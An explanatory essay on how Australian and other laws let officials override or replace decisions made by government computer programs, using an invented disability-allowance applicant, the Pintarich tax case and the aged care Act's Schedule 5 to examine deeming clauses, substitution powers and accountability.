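# Human override of automated government decisions: how laws provide for a program's errors, and whether officials correct them

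## Automated decisions, recommendations and the power to override them

Human override of automated government decisions means that an official can replace the result a program produces in someone's case, or refuse to follow it. Australian law has let programs make social security decisions since 2001. By November 2024 the country's Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), had found 46 federal Acts that authorise automated decisions, in fields including migration, biosecurity and veterans' entitlements. Some of those Acts only authorise automation. Others add safeguards, and many let a senior official replace the program's decision with a new one.

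Halina Brandt, an invented applicant, has a disability and applies for a weekly allowance that has two levels, $150 and $230. The regulation gives the higher level to anyone who needs another person's help to wash and dress on four or more days a week, and Halina needs that help on four. She fills in a paper form, a clerk types her answers into the agency's system, and a program puts her on the lower level, so she gets $80 a week less than she should. Anyone who compared her form with the regulation would see the mistake, but whether that person could do anything about it depends on how the law divides the work between the program and the agency's staff.

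### One wrong level under three arrangements

Suppose that the program decides Halina's level and nobody at the agency can change the result. Her level is then an automated decision, which is a decision with legal effect that a computer program produces without an official deciding the individual case. Australian courts, as the Attorney-General's Department explains, generally reserve the word "decision" for something final or operative and determinative, so a program that only gathers Halina's records for an official to read has not made a decision. A program that does decide needs express authority in legislation, according to *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's guidance for agencies that instruct it to draft federal bills. That authority does not by itself allow a human to correct the program's decision. When Halina rings the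 agency, the officer who answers opens the file, sees the four days and agrees with her, but can only tell her how to appeal.

If the program decides as before but an official has the power to replace the result, Halina still starts on $150. An official who notices the mistake can then make a new decision at $230, which replaces the program's. Lawyers call this statutory power a substitution power. Using it is one form of override, a term that also covers a human's refusal to follow a program's recommendation. The law often gives the substitution power to someone senior, such as the secretary who heads a department. A secretary is unlikely to read individual allowance files, so the work falls to a delegate, an official who exercises a power that the law gives to someone more senior. If the secretary hasn't delegated the power to anyone who handles cases like Halina's, the officer on the telephone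 is in much the same position as before.

The program might instead only recommend a level. A recommendation is a program's output that has no legal effect until an official adopts it. If the program recommends the lower level, and an official checks this against the form and sets the level at $230, that is also an override. It requires no substitution power, because the decision was already the official's to make. If the official never gets to the file, Halina has no decision and no money, whereas under a substitution power the same neglect leaves her on $150.

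Requiring an official to decide can be the safest of these arrangements, since a human has every file before anything takes effect, but much depends on what the human does with it. The Attorney-General's Department lists several ways programs contribute to decisions, including one in which an official signs off on a recommended decision after little or no analysis. The agency would then record a human decision, and Halina would get $150. The department accepts that some automated steps affect the final decision so strongly that they may warrant the safeguards that apply to fully automated decisions. Australian privacy law treats automated decisions and recommendations alike for one purpose. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must cover programs that "make or inform" decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests. The privacy regulator published guidance on this duty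 in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (OAIC, 2026).

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a program's output when other available information shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the program did not flag it. An official might approve $150 despite having Halina's form open on the desk, or never open the form because the screen showed no warning.

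Agencies can combine the arrangements. For sensitive decisions, the Attorney-General's Department discusses a design in which the program makes only favourable decisions and refers potentially adverse ones to an official. The department adds that where the law leaves no discretion and the official would have to reach the same result, the referral probably adds cost and delay for no tangible benefit. Halina's case suggests another difficulty. A grant of $150 looks favourable compared with nothing but adverse compared with $230, so an official would see her file only if the designers had classed the lower grant as adverse.

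### Three kinds of error

So far the cause of Halina's wrong level has not mattered. It matters a good deal to what an override can achieve.

The cause may be wrong data. The clerk misread the 4 on her form as a 1, and the program correctly gave the result that the regulation prescribes for someone who needs help on one day a week. An official who has the original form can find and correct the mistake, and nothing else needs fixing unless the bad entry came from a database that feeds other cases. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for agencies from the office that investigates complaints about them, recommends online checks that catch typing errors. It also recommends that agencies using third-party data consider giving people an opportunity to dispute it.

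The program may also depart from the legal rule. Suppose the clerk entered 4, but a programmer had written "more than four" where the regulation has "four or more". The Attorney-General's Department describes such mistakes as ranging from typographical slips to faulty logic, and they include code based on an oversimplified or mistaken reading of the law. A program can also fall out of step with the law when parliament amends an Act and nobody updates the code. An official who raises Halina to $230 corrects her case but leaves everyone else who needs help on exactly four days at the lower level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that one error in an automated system can produce a very large number of incorrect or invalid decisions. The guide suggests tying each rule in the program to the section of the Act it came from, so that a reader who knows the law can check the program against it.

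The remaining possibility is that the program applies the rule correctly but the rule gives a bad result. Say that Halina instead needs help on only two days a week, but on those days she has seizures and nobody can safely leave her alone. The regulation counts days, not hours. The clerk enters 2, the program compares 2 with 4, and $150 is the lawful answer, although Halina needs more care than many people who receive $230. Comparing the output with the law won't reveal this kind of error, because the two agree, so someone has to judge whether the result itself is bad.

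It is also much harder to override. The Attorney-General's Department describes a narrow substitution power, suited to decisions with only one possible answer on the facts and the law, that lets an official replace an incorrect decision with the correct one. That power cannot help Halina, because her decision is already correct. The department also describes a wider power, for decisions with several lawful answers, that lets an official replace an undesirable decision with a preferable one. That would help her only if the regulation allowed $230 in a case like hers. If it does not, somebody has to change the regulation or give officials an express power to depart from it.

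A bad rule is easy to confuse with a departure from the rule. Suppose the regulation had not mentioned days and had required the secretary to grant the higher level to anyone with severe needs, but the agency had built a program that counted days. Halina's $150 would look the same from outside, but the fault would lie in the program, which applied a fixed test where the law required a judgement about the individual. Administrative lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman lists it among the ways automation can lead to an invalid exercise of power. An official with a substitution power could correct the result without changing the regulation.

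### Fixed rules and machine learning

Halina's program is of the simplest type, which follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. The Attorney-General's Department gives the similar example of a program that works out an applicant's age from identity documents and approves a payment if the applicant is over 18. Programs at the other end of the range use machine learning, deriving patterns from past cases and applying them to new ones. In the department's example, a program would infer from earlier applications and decisions whether a new application meets the test for a payment for charitable purposes.

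All the errors described above can occur with both kinds of program. A wrong entry is as likely to produce a wrong result from a learned pattern as from a written instruction, and a program that has faithfully learned a bad rule will still give bad results. The type of program makes the most difference when the error is a departure from the legal rule. In Halina's case somebody could find the words "more than four" in the code. A machine-learning program may contain no such line, and the department notes that even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular outcome. The program may also have learned from outdated or discriminatory data. This error counts as a departure from the legal rule rather than as wrong data, because every fact on the applicant's own file may be right.

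Override is a problem for simple systems as well as advanced ones. Most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government runs on relatively simple rules, and the country's aged care assessment tool, whose results assessors cannot override, uses a rules-based algorithm to sort older people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *aged care single assessment system*. The range of decisions that programs can make may be growing. In July 2026 iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described a disability insurance bill that would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Two careful officials could lawfully reach different answers on such decisions, which makes it harder to establish that the program's answer was wrong.

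### Override and appeal

Halina may have a right to challenge her level whether or not anyone at the agency can override it. In Australia an applicant can often ask for internal review, in which another officer of the same agency, usually a more senior one, reconsiders the decision. External review goes to the Administrative Review Tribunal, an independent body that takes the decision-maker's place and considers whether the decision was the "correct or preferable" one. Both are appeals in the ordinary sense, and the applicant has to suspect that something is wrong and start the process.

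An override takes place inside the agency and may not require a complaint. The official who notices the 4 on the form can correct the level that afternoon without any action from Halina, who may never have heard of the four-day rule. This matters most for people who do not complain. The Attorney-General's Department concludes from Robodebt, the automated program through which the Australian government pursued welfare debts, that considerable harm can occur before complaint-based reviews stop unlawful action. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt considered human intervention one of the most effective safeguards against the failure of automated systems.

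Internal review, like an override, happens inside the agency, but an applicant with a right of review can insist on an answer, while one hoping for an override usually cannot. A law can narrow this gap by requiring the person who holds a substitution power to consider using it, on an applicant's request or otherwise. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks agencies to consider whether the law should include such a duty. Without one, Halina can write to the agency and the official can leave her letter unanswered.

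For that reason a substitution power is a poor replacement for an appeal, and the Attorney-General's Department presents it as separate from merits review and additional to it. A case may need both, because an official may replace a right decision with a wrong one. This is presumably why the Office of Parliamentary Counsel wants drafters to settle whether an applicant can seek review of the substituted decision as well.

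### Who answers for the decision

An official who can override a program can also be asked why they let its result stand. Political scientists would call this accountability, a term that needs defining because it is used approvingly in so many ways. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a case like Halina's, the official would have to explain and justify the decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

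The actor may be an individual official or a whole agency. The forum may be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences include fines, disciplinary measures and bad publicity. Blocking or amending the decision also counts, as when a tribunal raises Halina's amount to $230. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums even though most can only investigate and recommend, because parliament can take up their findings and put pressure on the minister.

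Bovens holds that officials must be able to face consequences, since without that possibility they are only supplying information. Other scholars require only reporting and debate. Transparency falls short of accountability for a similar reason. If the agency published its code, Halina's lawyer might find the words "more than four", but publication alone would not oblige anyone to respond. Bovens's later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official accountable. An agency with conscientious staff could have the virtue and still lack any way for Halina, or anyone acting for her, to hold it to account.

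A program cannot be the actor in such a relationship, so a person or an organisation has to give the explanation. Where nobody can change the program's result, the head of the agency can still answer to parliament for adopting the program, but no official has done anything in Halina's own case that they could be asked to justify. Where an official has a substitution power, they can be asked why they did or didn't use it. An official who adopts a recommendation has made the decision and must give reasons for it, even if the only real reason is that the program recommended $150.

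## Why a law that expects the program to err makes someone answerable

The law has to specify which official a tribunal or minister can ask to justify Halina's $150. If a program made the decision, nobody at the agency did anything in her case, so drafters create a legal fiction with a deeming clause, a provision that treats the program's decision as the decision of a named official. The tribunal or minister then has someone to question, but that official may be unable to correct the mistake.

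### Section 6A and what it leaves out

The Australian parliament enacted an early deeming clause in June 2001, when it added section 6A to the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section's two sentences appear in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Family and Community Services and Veterans' Affairs Legislation Amendment (Debt Recovery) Act* (2001). One allows the secretary of the department to "arrange for the use, under the Secretary's control, of computer programs" for any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law. The other provides that a decision a program makes in this way "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

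If section 6A covered Halina's allowance, the $150 would count in law as the secretary's own decision, even though the secretary has never heard of her. It would have the same legal force as a decision by a human official, and if Halina challenged it, there would be no argument about whose decision it was. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel considers that accountability requires a bill authorising automated decisions to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for them. Drafters usually do this with a deeming clause of this kind.

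In Bovens's terms, section 6A identifies the secretary as an actor but gives the secretary nothing to do. It does not give the secretary power to replace a wrong decision, so by itself it would leave the secretary responsible for an error that the secretary could not fix. It also does not require anyone to check the program's results, tell Halina that a program decided her case, or record mistakes.

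Some later provisions include an express power to substitute a new decision for the program's. Section 101B in AustLII's text of the *National Health Act 1953* also lets a minister and a secretary use programs under the secretary's control, but it includes this power alongside the deeming clause.

British law avoids the fiction by openly letting the computer decide and making a particular officer responsible for running it. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, lets either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make a decision that falls to the Secretary of State. This brings responsibility closer to the people who could find a fault in the code, whereas section 6A places it at the top of the department. A separate power, called revision, provides for correction. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that advises on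 benefits, says in *Not finding fault any ground revisions* that revision lets a decision-maker fix a decision that was wrong when it was made, with full retrospective effect.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

A deeming clause determines whose decision the program's output is. It presupposes a decision, and in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges disagreed about when a decision exists.

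In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who received the request, discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. Celantano noted that he wanted the tax itself paid while the office considered the interest. But Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

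Celantano typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter, which he did not read before it went out. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this sum as a payout figure that included estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on that date. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest, refused to cancel most of it, and in 2016 agreed to cancel only part.

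Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, so it could not decide the matter again. Both sides accepted that if the letter recorded a decision, the 2016 decision was unlawful. The outcome therefore depended on whether anyone had made a decision in 2014.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would discharge both the tax and the interest. But he lost because they held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about giving Pintarich time to pay but none about the interest, which he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel.

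Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, whether there was a decision depended on whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He considered Celantano to be in the same position as an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. He wrote that it would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law" if an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He also noted that the bank had relied on the letter when it lent money. He doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare, because human and automated decision-making increasingly depend on each other, and he wrote that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static".

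*ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, by the law firm Sladen Legal, reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. The majority's test therefore stands, though it has had critics. The title of *'It is a bad look'*, an article in a tax law journal, is how a senior tax official described the refusal to cancel the interest.

Neither opinion settles what happens when a program works alone, because a person typed the figures into the template and Pintarich argued that the letter expressed the Deputy Commissioner's decision, not that a computer had made one. The majority's test would still have odd results if courts applied it to Halina's program. Nobody reached a conclusion about her level, so there would be no decision, however official the letter looked. She could argue that the $150 had no legal force, but that would not get her $230. If the program had mistakenly given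 her $230, the agency could say it had never made a decision.

Section 6A probably prevents this in social security. It refers to a decision "made by the operation of a computer program", a phrase that makes little sense if every decision needs a human mind. Justice Kerr cited a similar provision on business names as an example of a legislature letting computers decide. The majority's test remains a problem for outputs that no such provision covers, which may well include an ordinary letter template.

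Justice Kerr's approach protects people who rely on what an agency sends them, but it also treats the program's mistakes as decisions that bind the agency until someone with legal power corrects them. The majority's approach makes correction too easy, since an agency can disregard a mistake without using any legal power or justifying a change of mind. An express override provision would improve on both. The agency could correct the mistake, but an official would have to replace one decision with another, and the person affected would know who had done it.

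### What an override provision adds

An override provision is a clause that expressly lets an official replace a program's decision with their own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects drafters to include one whenever a bill authorises an automated system. The five arguments for including one vary in strength, and each is weaker where an Act already gives officials ordinary powers to review decisions.

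Social security is a useful test because section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* (Federal Register of Legislation, as in force in December 2025) has no accompanying override provision, but the Act contains extensive review powers. Under section 126, the secretary may review an officer's decision if satisfied that there is sufficient reason to, whether or not anyone has applied, and may set it aside and substitute a new one. Under section 135, if the person affected applies, the secretary, the head of the payments agency Centrelink, or an authorised review officer must review the decision.

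The most modest argument is that an override provision shows parliament did not treat the program's output as conclusive. Without one, an agency might argue that parliament meant the results to stand, because it authorised the program and attributed its decisions to the secretary. But a right of appeal is equally good evidence that parliament expected mistakes, and sections 126 and 135 show that social security decisions can be corrected. The argument is stronger where an Act excludes or restricts review. An override provision may also matter inside an agency, where staff can come to treat the program's answer as final.

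The power itself matters more, because a tribunal, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee can then ask whether anyone looked at Halina's form and why the lower level remained. Section 126 appears to provide this power already, though showing that it applies to a program's decision takes some work. A person cannot apply for review of a decision that the secretary made "himself or herself", and section 6A treats the program's decision as the secretary's. Read literally, section 6A would take away Halina's right to internal review.

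The drafters seem to have seen the difficulty. Under section 129, the decisions open to review include determinations that the secretary "is taken" to have made. Section 126, which lets the secretary act without an application, has no matching words. The secretary can probably use it anyway, because the rule against secretaries reviewing their own decisions applies only when somebody has applied. A reader has to infer this from several sections, whereas an override provision states it directly.

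Ordinary review law also assumes in places that a human made the original decision. When the secretary's department cuts or cancels a payment and the recipient seeks review, section 131 lets the secretary keep paying the old amount until the review is over. Except in certain penalty cases, the secretary can do this only if the decision depended on a person's discretion or opinion. If a program cut the payment by applying a fixed rule, the recipient would struggle to meet that condition and might have to live on the lower amount during the review.

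Override provisions are most useful where officials would otherwise doubt that they could reopen a completed decision. Lawyers call an official *functus officio* when they have finished their legal task and have no power to repeat it. The majority in Pintarich adopted an earlier judge's view that an outward act makes a conclusion final and stops the decision-maker from revisiting it at will. The Federal Court of Australia noted, however, that an official can sometimes treat a decision as void and remake it, if the original mistake was serious enough to deprive it of legal force. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act also lets officials exercise statutory powers from time to time as occasion requires, but whether that allows them to reverse a decision in someone's case depends on the particular Act.

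Before correcting the error in Halina's case, an officer who spots it would thus have to work out whether the program's mistake made the decision void. Few officers who answer the telephone could do that, and a cautious one would leave the $150 as it is. Under an override provision, the officer doesn't need to answer that question. Section 126 largely removes the need in social security too, since the secretary can review a decision even while an appeal is before the tribunal. The tax office had no such provision to rely on in Pintarich, where it accepted that a decision in 2014 would have ruled out a different one in 2016.

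A clear power to reopen decisions can also hurt people. If the letter to Pintarich had counted as a decision, and the tax office had held the power to substitute a new one, the office might have reversed the decision after he had borrowed the money. The Attorney-General's Department therefore wants any such power weighed against the need for finality, and notes that some existing laws protect people who acted on an agency's mistake.

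An override provision strengthens accountability by weakening the excuse that the computer decided. A deeming clause removes part of that excuse by making the decision legally the secretary's. But under that clause alone, the secretary could still say that the law attributed the program's mistake to them and gave them no way to change it. A substitution power removes that defence. If a delegate reads Halina's letter, sees the four days and leaves her on $150, the delegate has chosen to do so and can be made to explain it.

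Giving officials the power to override the program works well for making them answerable for errors they know about, but much less well for other errors. If the law treats a million automated decisions as a secretary's own, the secretary has not chosen to let any particular one stand. The secretary can say that they had the power to override the decision but nobody had raised the case.

The strength of that answer depends on whether officials must look for errors, and legislatures usually write only that an official "may" substitute a decision. Under section 126, likewise, the secretary may review a decision when satisfied that there is sufficient reason, but need not look for reasons. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most frameworks for automated decisions do not oblige an official to substitute a decision even after someone has identified an error. The department explains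 that a new decision sometimes changes nothing, for instance because it concerns a past event. That is a fair reason not to require a new decision every time, but it does not excuse an official from considering one. The department suggests that the law could require officials to consider one once an error has come to light, though this duty would not cover errors that nobody has noticed.

Courts have occasionally interpreted "may" as imposing a duty. In *Julius v Bishop of Oxford*, a British case of 1880, the House of Lords accepted that the purpose of a power can oblige its holder to use it, but found no such duty on the facts. Relying on courts to find a duty is unwise when parliament can write one into the law, as it did in section 126A of the Social Security (Administration) Act. If the secretary sets a young person's allowance using an estimate of a parent's maintenance income, that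 section requires a review once the year is over and the secretary has enough information to do without the estimate. An event that the agency can observe triggers the duty, and the young person need not complain. Section 126 of the same Act has no such trigger. It was in force throughout Robodebt, and the unlawful debts still accumulated.

The remaining argument is that overrides can create a record of the program's errors. If an official replaces $150 with $230 and writes down why, the agency has evidence that the program mishandles people who need help on exactly four days. Twenty such entries would be unlikely to be a coincidence. But a power to substitute decisions does not itself require officials to write down their reasons. Sections 136 and 138 entitle social security recipients who apply for review to written notice with reasons, findings of fact and the evidence behind them, but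 these sections do not apply when the secretary reviews a decision without an application. Section 138D of the same Act does require written notice and reasons when the tax commissioner reconsiders certain student loan decisions on the commissioner's own initiative. Parliament could attach the same requirement to every override. Even then, the record would contain only corrected errors, so an agency could mistake a short list for a sign that the program was working.

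In social security, ordinary review already gives officials most of the legal power that an override provision would, so adding one would mainly make that power clearer. The case for an override provision is much stronger under an Act that authorises a program to make decisions but gives officials no general power to revisit them.

### The moral crumple zone

The argument so far assumes that an official who can correct a decision deserves blame for not doing so. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gives reason to doubt this in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame despite having had little control over the system, while the technology and the organisation behind it are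 largely shielded from blame.

Two of Elish's cases are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves and lost control of it. Accounts of both accidents focused on human error, with too little attention, in Elish's view, to the position in which the design of the system had put the operators and pilots.

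An override provision could do the same to a benefits official. Senior managers choose the program, a contractor writes "more than four" into the code, and a delegate with two hundred files to clear by Friday approves Halina's $150. When the mistake comes out, the agency can point to the delegate's power to override and ask why they didn't use it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a related criticism, that human oversight can lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. The title of Ben Wagner's 2019 article, *Liable, But Not In Control?*, sums up the worry about the delegate. The Attorney-General's Department cites it among academic work that stresses the importance of human oversight.

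The letter to Pintarich shows how easily the wrong person can be blamed. According to the tax office's later, fuller explanation, reported in Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system did not let Celantano change the wording or the interest figure, or even see the letter before it went out. He therefore had no opportunity to catch the mistake, although he had more legal authority than he realised. Someone who read only that he sent the letter without checking it might think he was careless, and Justice Kerr's comparison with an official who signs an unread letter encourages that view. The office has since removed the unclear wording from the template, which was a job for whoever maintained the template, not for Celantano.

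Elish's objection does not fully apply to government decisions. The pilots of Flight 447 had only a few minutes to understand what was happening, while an official can usually put a file aside and return to it the next day. Officials more often have difficulty because they have too many files or because their screen shows little besides the result, and agencies can address both problems.

The best reply to Elish is that the law must give power, information and responsibility to the same person. The officer who took Halina's call had the form open on the screen but had no power to change her level. The secretary has the power and the formal responsibility but will never see the form. It would be unfair to blame either of them personally for leaving the $150 in place. A delegate who has the form, the authority to change the level and enough time to read the file can reasonably answer for what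 happened to Halina.

But that delegate should not have to answer for the code, since nobody working through individual files could have prevented the mistake in it. Under section 6A the program runs under the secretary's control, so there is a legal basis for making the secretary explain how the agency tested it and how the agency responded as corrections mounted. The secretary should also have to answer if the agency gave its delegates the power to override but no access to the original forms.

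## Drafting the power to replace a program's decision

A delegate who has Halina's form and enough time to read it still needs a clause that lets them act on what they find. The clause's usefulness depends on details such as whether it covers every result the delegate thinks is wrong or only some of them. Schedule 5 of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care (Consequential and Transitional Provisions) Act 2024* (2024) contains an unusually full version, written for Australia's move from its old aged care law to its new one in November 2025.

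Schedule 5 applies only to action that the secretary of the aged care department has to take under the transitional Act, and only under provisions that the minister lists in rules. The assessment tool that sets older people's funding levels works under the main Aged Care Act 2024, so nobody can use Schedule 5 to change the tool's results. Despite this narrow scope, Schedule 5 covers nearly every stage from the decision to use a program to the public report on its mistakes.

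### Schedule 5, clause by clause

The secretary, whom the Act calls the System Governor, may arrange in writing for computer programs to take "administrative action" under the secretary's oversight. Besides decisions, this phrase covers exercising a power, performing a duty, sending a notice, and refusing or failing to do any of these. If Halina's program came under such a clause and stalled without setting a level, an official could apparently correct the failure as if it were a wrong decision. The Attorney-General's Department found federal laws inconsistent on whether programs may take these other actions. It thought that covering them would extend the safeguards to them, but might add costs without a clear benefit where an action doesn't directly affect anyone's rights.

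The minister's rules, rather than the Act, list the decisions a program may make. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), the Senate committees that examine bills generally expect the Act to contain this list, and an agency that leaves it to rules should justify doing so. Parliament can usually disallow such rules, but it cannot disallow the secretary's arrangement to use a program, because Schedule 5 provides that the arrangement is not a legislative instrument.

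Under the deeming clause, the program's action under the arrangement is "treated, for all purposes, as administrative action taken by the System Governor". This is much like section 6A in social security law, but Schedule 5 also requires the secretary to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program takes only action the secretary could validly take. That makes testing the code a legal duty of the person with authority over the whole system, rather than of a delegate who handles individual cases.

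If the secretary neglects this duty, the program's action is still valid, so Halina could not have the decision about her $150 set aside just because the agency skipped its tests. A reasonable argument for this rule is that one missed test could otherwise cast doubt on every decision the program had made, including the correct ones. An ombudsman or a parliamentary committee could still ask the secretary what steps the department took.

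Schedule 5 also preserves the secretary's power to act without the program, so an official who knows that a case is unusual can decide it before the program does. This is better than correcting the program's decision afterwards.

The substitution power is a single sentence that lets the secretary replace the program's action if satisfied that the action "is not correct". This test helps people whose data was wrong because it depends on the action, not on how well the program worked. When the clerk entered 1 instead of 4 on Halina's form, the program did what its programmers intended, so a power that required a malfunction would not have helped her. The secretary can also act without anyone applying.

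A further clause sets the date from which the new decision applies. The official may name a date, including a past one, but no earlier than the day the program acted. If the official names no date, the new decision applies from the day the program acted. Suppose an official raised Halina to $230 after 20 weeks on the lower level. Unless the official chose a later date, the agency would owe her $80 for each of the 20 weeks, or $1,600. The default helps her because she gets all the arrears even if a busy official leaves the date blank.

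But the same default applies when a correction lowers a payment. If the program had wrongly put someone on $230, a delegate who lowered the amount to $150 and left the date blank would have created a $1,600 overpayment, which the agency might then try to recover. Schedule 5 makes no exception to the default for such cases, which seems strange given Australia's experience with Robodebt.

When the secretary substitutes a decision, the person affected must receive written notice within 14 days, including how to apply for reconsideration. The notice need not give reasons, and it goes only to people in whose cases someone has already found an error. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel considered it good practice to tell all people subject to an automated decision that a program made it, but Schedule 5 contains no such duty. If Halina's $150 stood, nothing in the Schedule would require the agency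 to tell her that no human had looked at her form.

The department must state on its website that it has arranged to use a program and which legal provisions the arrangement covers. The drafting guidance recommended publishing more, including the steps the agency had taken to keep the program's decisions lawful and its arrangements for quality assurance.

Finally, the department's annual report must give the total number of substituted actions, the kinds of substituted action, and the kinds of program action that the secretary was satisfied were not correct. The last item covers errors whether or not the secretary fixed them, so if a delegate found a mistake and decided to leave it, the report should still mention that kind of mistake.

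The number of substitutions is harder to use because Schedule 5 does not require the department to report how many times the program acted. If the department reported 40 substitutions in a year, the override rate, the share of all outputs that humans replace, would be 2% if the program had acted 2,000 times but 0.002% if it had acted two million times. Even the override rate would not show how many wrong results nobody noticed. The word "kinds" is also vague. A department could comply by reporting that it had corrected some decisions about access to services, without revealing an error that affected people who need help on exactly four days. The secretary may include further information, but a department whose program is doing badly has little reason to volunteer it.

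### How other statutes deal with a wrong result

Most Australian provisions are far shorter. In *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, Jobberns and Guihot (2024) examined 35 federal laws that let computers make decisions and found that the vast majority use the same two-part form as section 6A. Parliament enacted most of these provisions with little or no debate, often as part of long bills on several subjects.

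Small differences between these sections affect who is responsible for an error. Section 223 of the family assistance administration Act, which came from the same 2001 bill as section 6A, lets a program make decisions that belong to "the Secretary or any other officer" and treats all of them as the secretary's. The secretary therefore becomes legally responsible when a program takes over a junior officer's work.

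Section 12A of the Child Support (Assessment) Act 1989, added in 2012, splits the responsibility instead. The secretary arranges for the program, while the child support registrar controls it and is treated as having made its decisions. The registrar may therefore have to defend the results of a system that the secretary chose. Neither section gives officials the power to substitute a decision, so an official who finds an error must look for that power elsewhere in the Act.

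Section 495B of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace a program's decision, but only with one more favourable to the applicant. A person can ask for a correction under such a clause without risking a worse outcome.

German law focuses more on keeping unsuitable cases away from the program. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only where a law permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Under section 155 of the Fiscal Code, a tax office may assess someone's tax automatically if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Taxpayers can provide such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return.

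A field like that would have helped Halina in the version of her case where she needs help two days a week and has seizures. She could have described the seizures, and an official would have read her description before anyone set her level. But the official would still have had to apply a regulation that counts days. Sending a case to an official lets them consider facts that the program cannot use, but it does not give them any more power to depart from the rule.

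Finland's 2023 amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act also confine automated decisions to matters that need no case-by-case judgement, or where an official has already exercised that judgement. The person must also be able to ask the authority to reconsider the decision free of charge. An Australian substitution power usually lets the agency choose whether to look at a case again, whereas the Finnish rule lets the applicant require it to, although someone who doesn't suspect an error will not use the rule.

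### "Not correct", "not preferable" or unsuitable

The drafting guidance of November 2025 set a wider test than Schedule 5. Under the guidance, the person who arranges for a program should be able to substitute their own decision if satisfied that the program's decision "is not the correct or preferable one". For a rule with a single lawful answer, such as Halina's four-day rule, the two tests produce the same result.

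The two powers can lead to different outcomes when the law leaves room for judgement. Suppose the agency may backdate a claim if the applicant had a good reason for applying late, and Halina was in hospital for two months. One careful official might accept six weeks of the delay and another might accept all of it. If a program accepts six weeks, its decision may be lawful, and a delegate who can replace only incorrect decisions could not change it. A delegate with the wider power could decide that eight weeks is preferable.

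The narrow test can help an agency that automates thousands of decisions give similar answers to people in similar positions. Officials who can substitute whatever decision they prefer may undo that consistency. A narrow test also makes the new decision easier to check afterwards, because a reviewer can compare it with the facts and the law.

That argument is strongest for decisions that involve no judgement, where the wider wording makes no practical difference. It is much weaker where programs exercise discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel suggested that agencies which automate discretionary decisions might need procedures listing the circumstances in which an official would always be satisfied of something. Such procedures replace judgement with a fixed rule that the agency wrote itself. People whose circumstances the agency did not foresee will then need an official who can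 depart from that rule. "Correct or preferable" is therefore the safer default, and a drafter who prefers "not correct" should be sure that nobody will later extend the program to decisions with more than one lawful answer.

Neither wording helps Halina if she has seizures on two days a week, because $150 is then the only lawful amount. She needs a third test, which lets an official depart from the regulation when its result is unsuitable for her. But whoever wrote the regulation presumably counted days because they are predictable and easy to verify. Under a loose exception, the amount someone receives may depend on which delegate decides the case, and the total cost is hard to predict. A drafter can reduce both problems by defining the ground narrowly, for example as needs substantially greater than those of other people at the same level, and by letting the official move the person up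 only one level.

Governments can also change the law to suit the program. Schedule 6 of the transitional Act gave the minister a temporary power to modify how the new aged care law operates, and one of its examples is a rule that modifies a provision "so as to make it amenable to automation". The power lasted for 12 months, and any rules made under it expire within another 12. Changing a rule so that a program can apply it may be sensible, but it also changes what counts as an error. If a rule about severe needs becomes a rule about days, some results that an official could have corrected under the old rule will be correct under the new one.

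### Who may use the power, and on what terms

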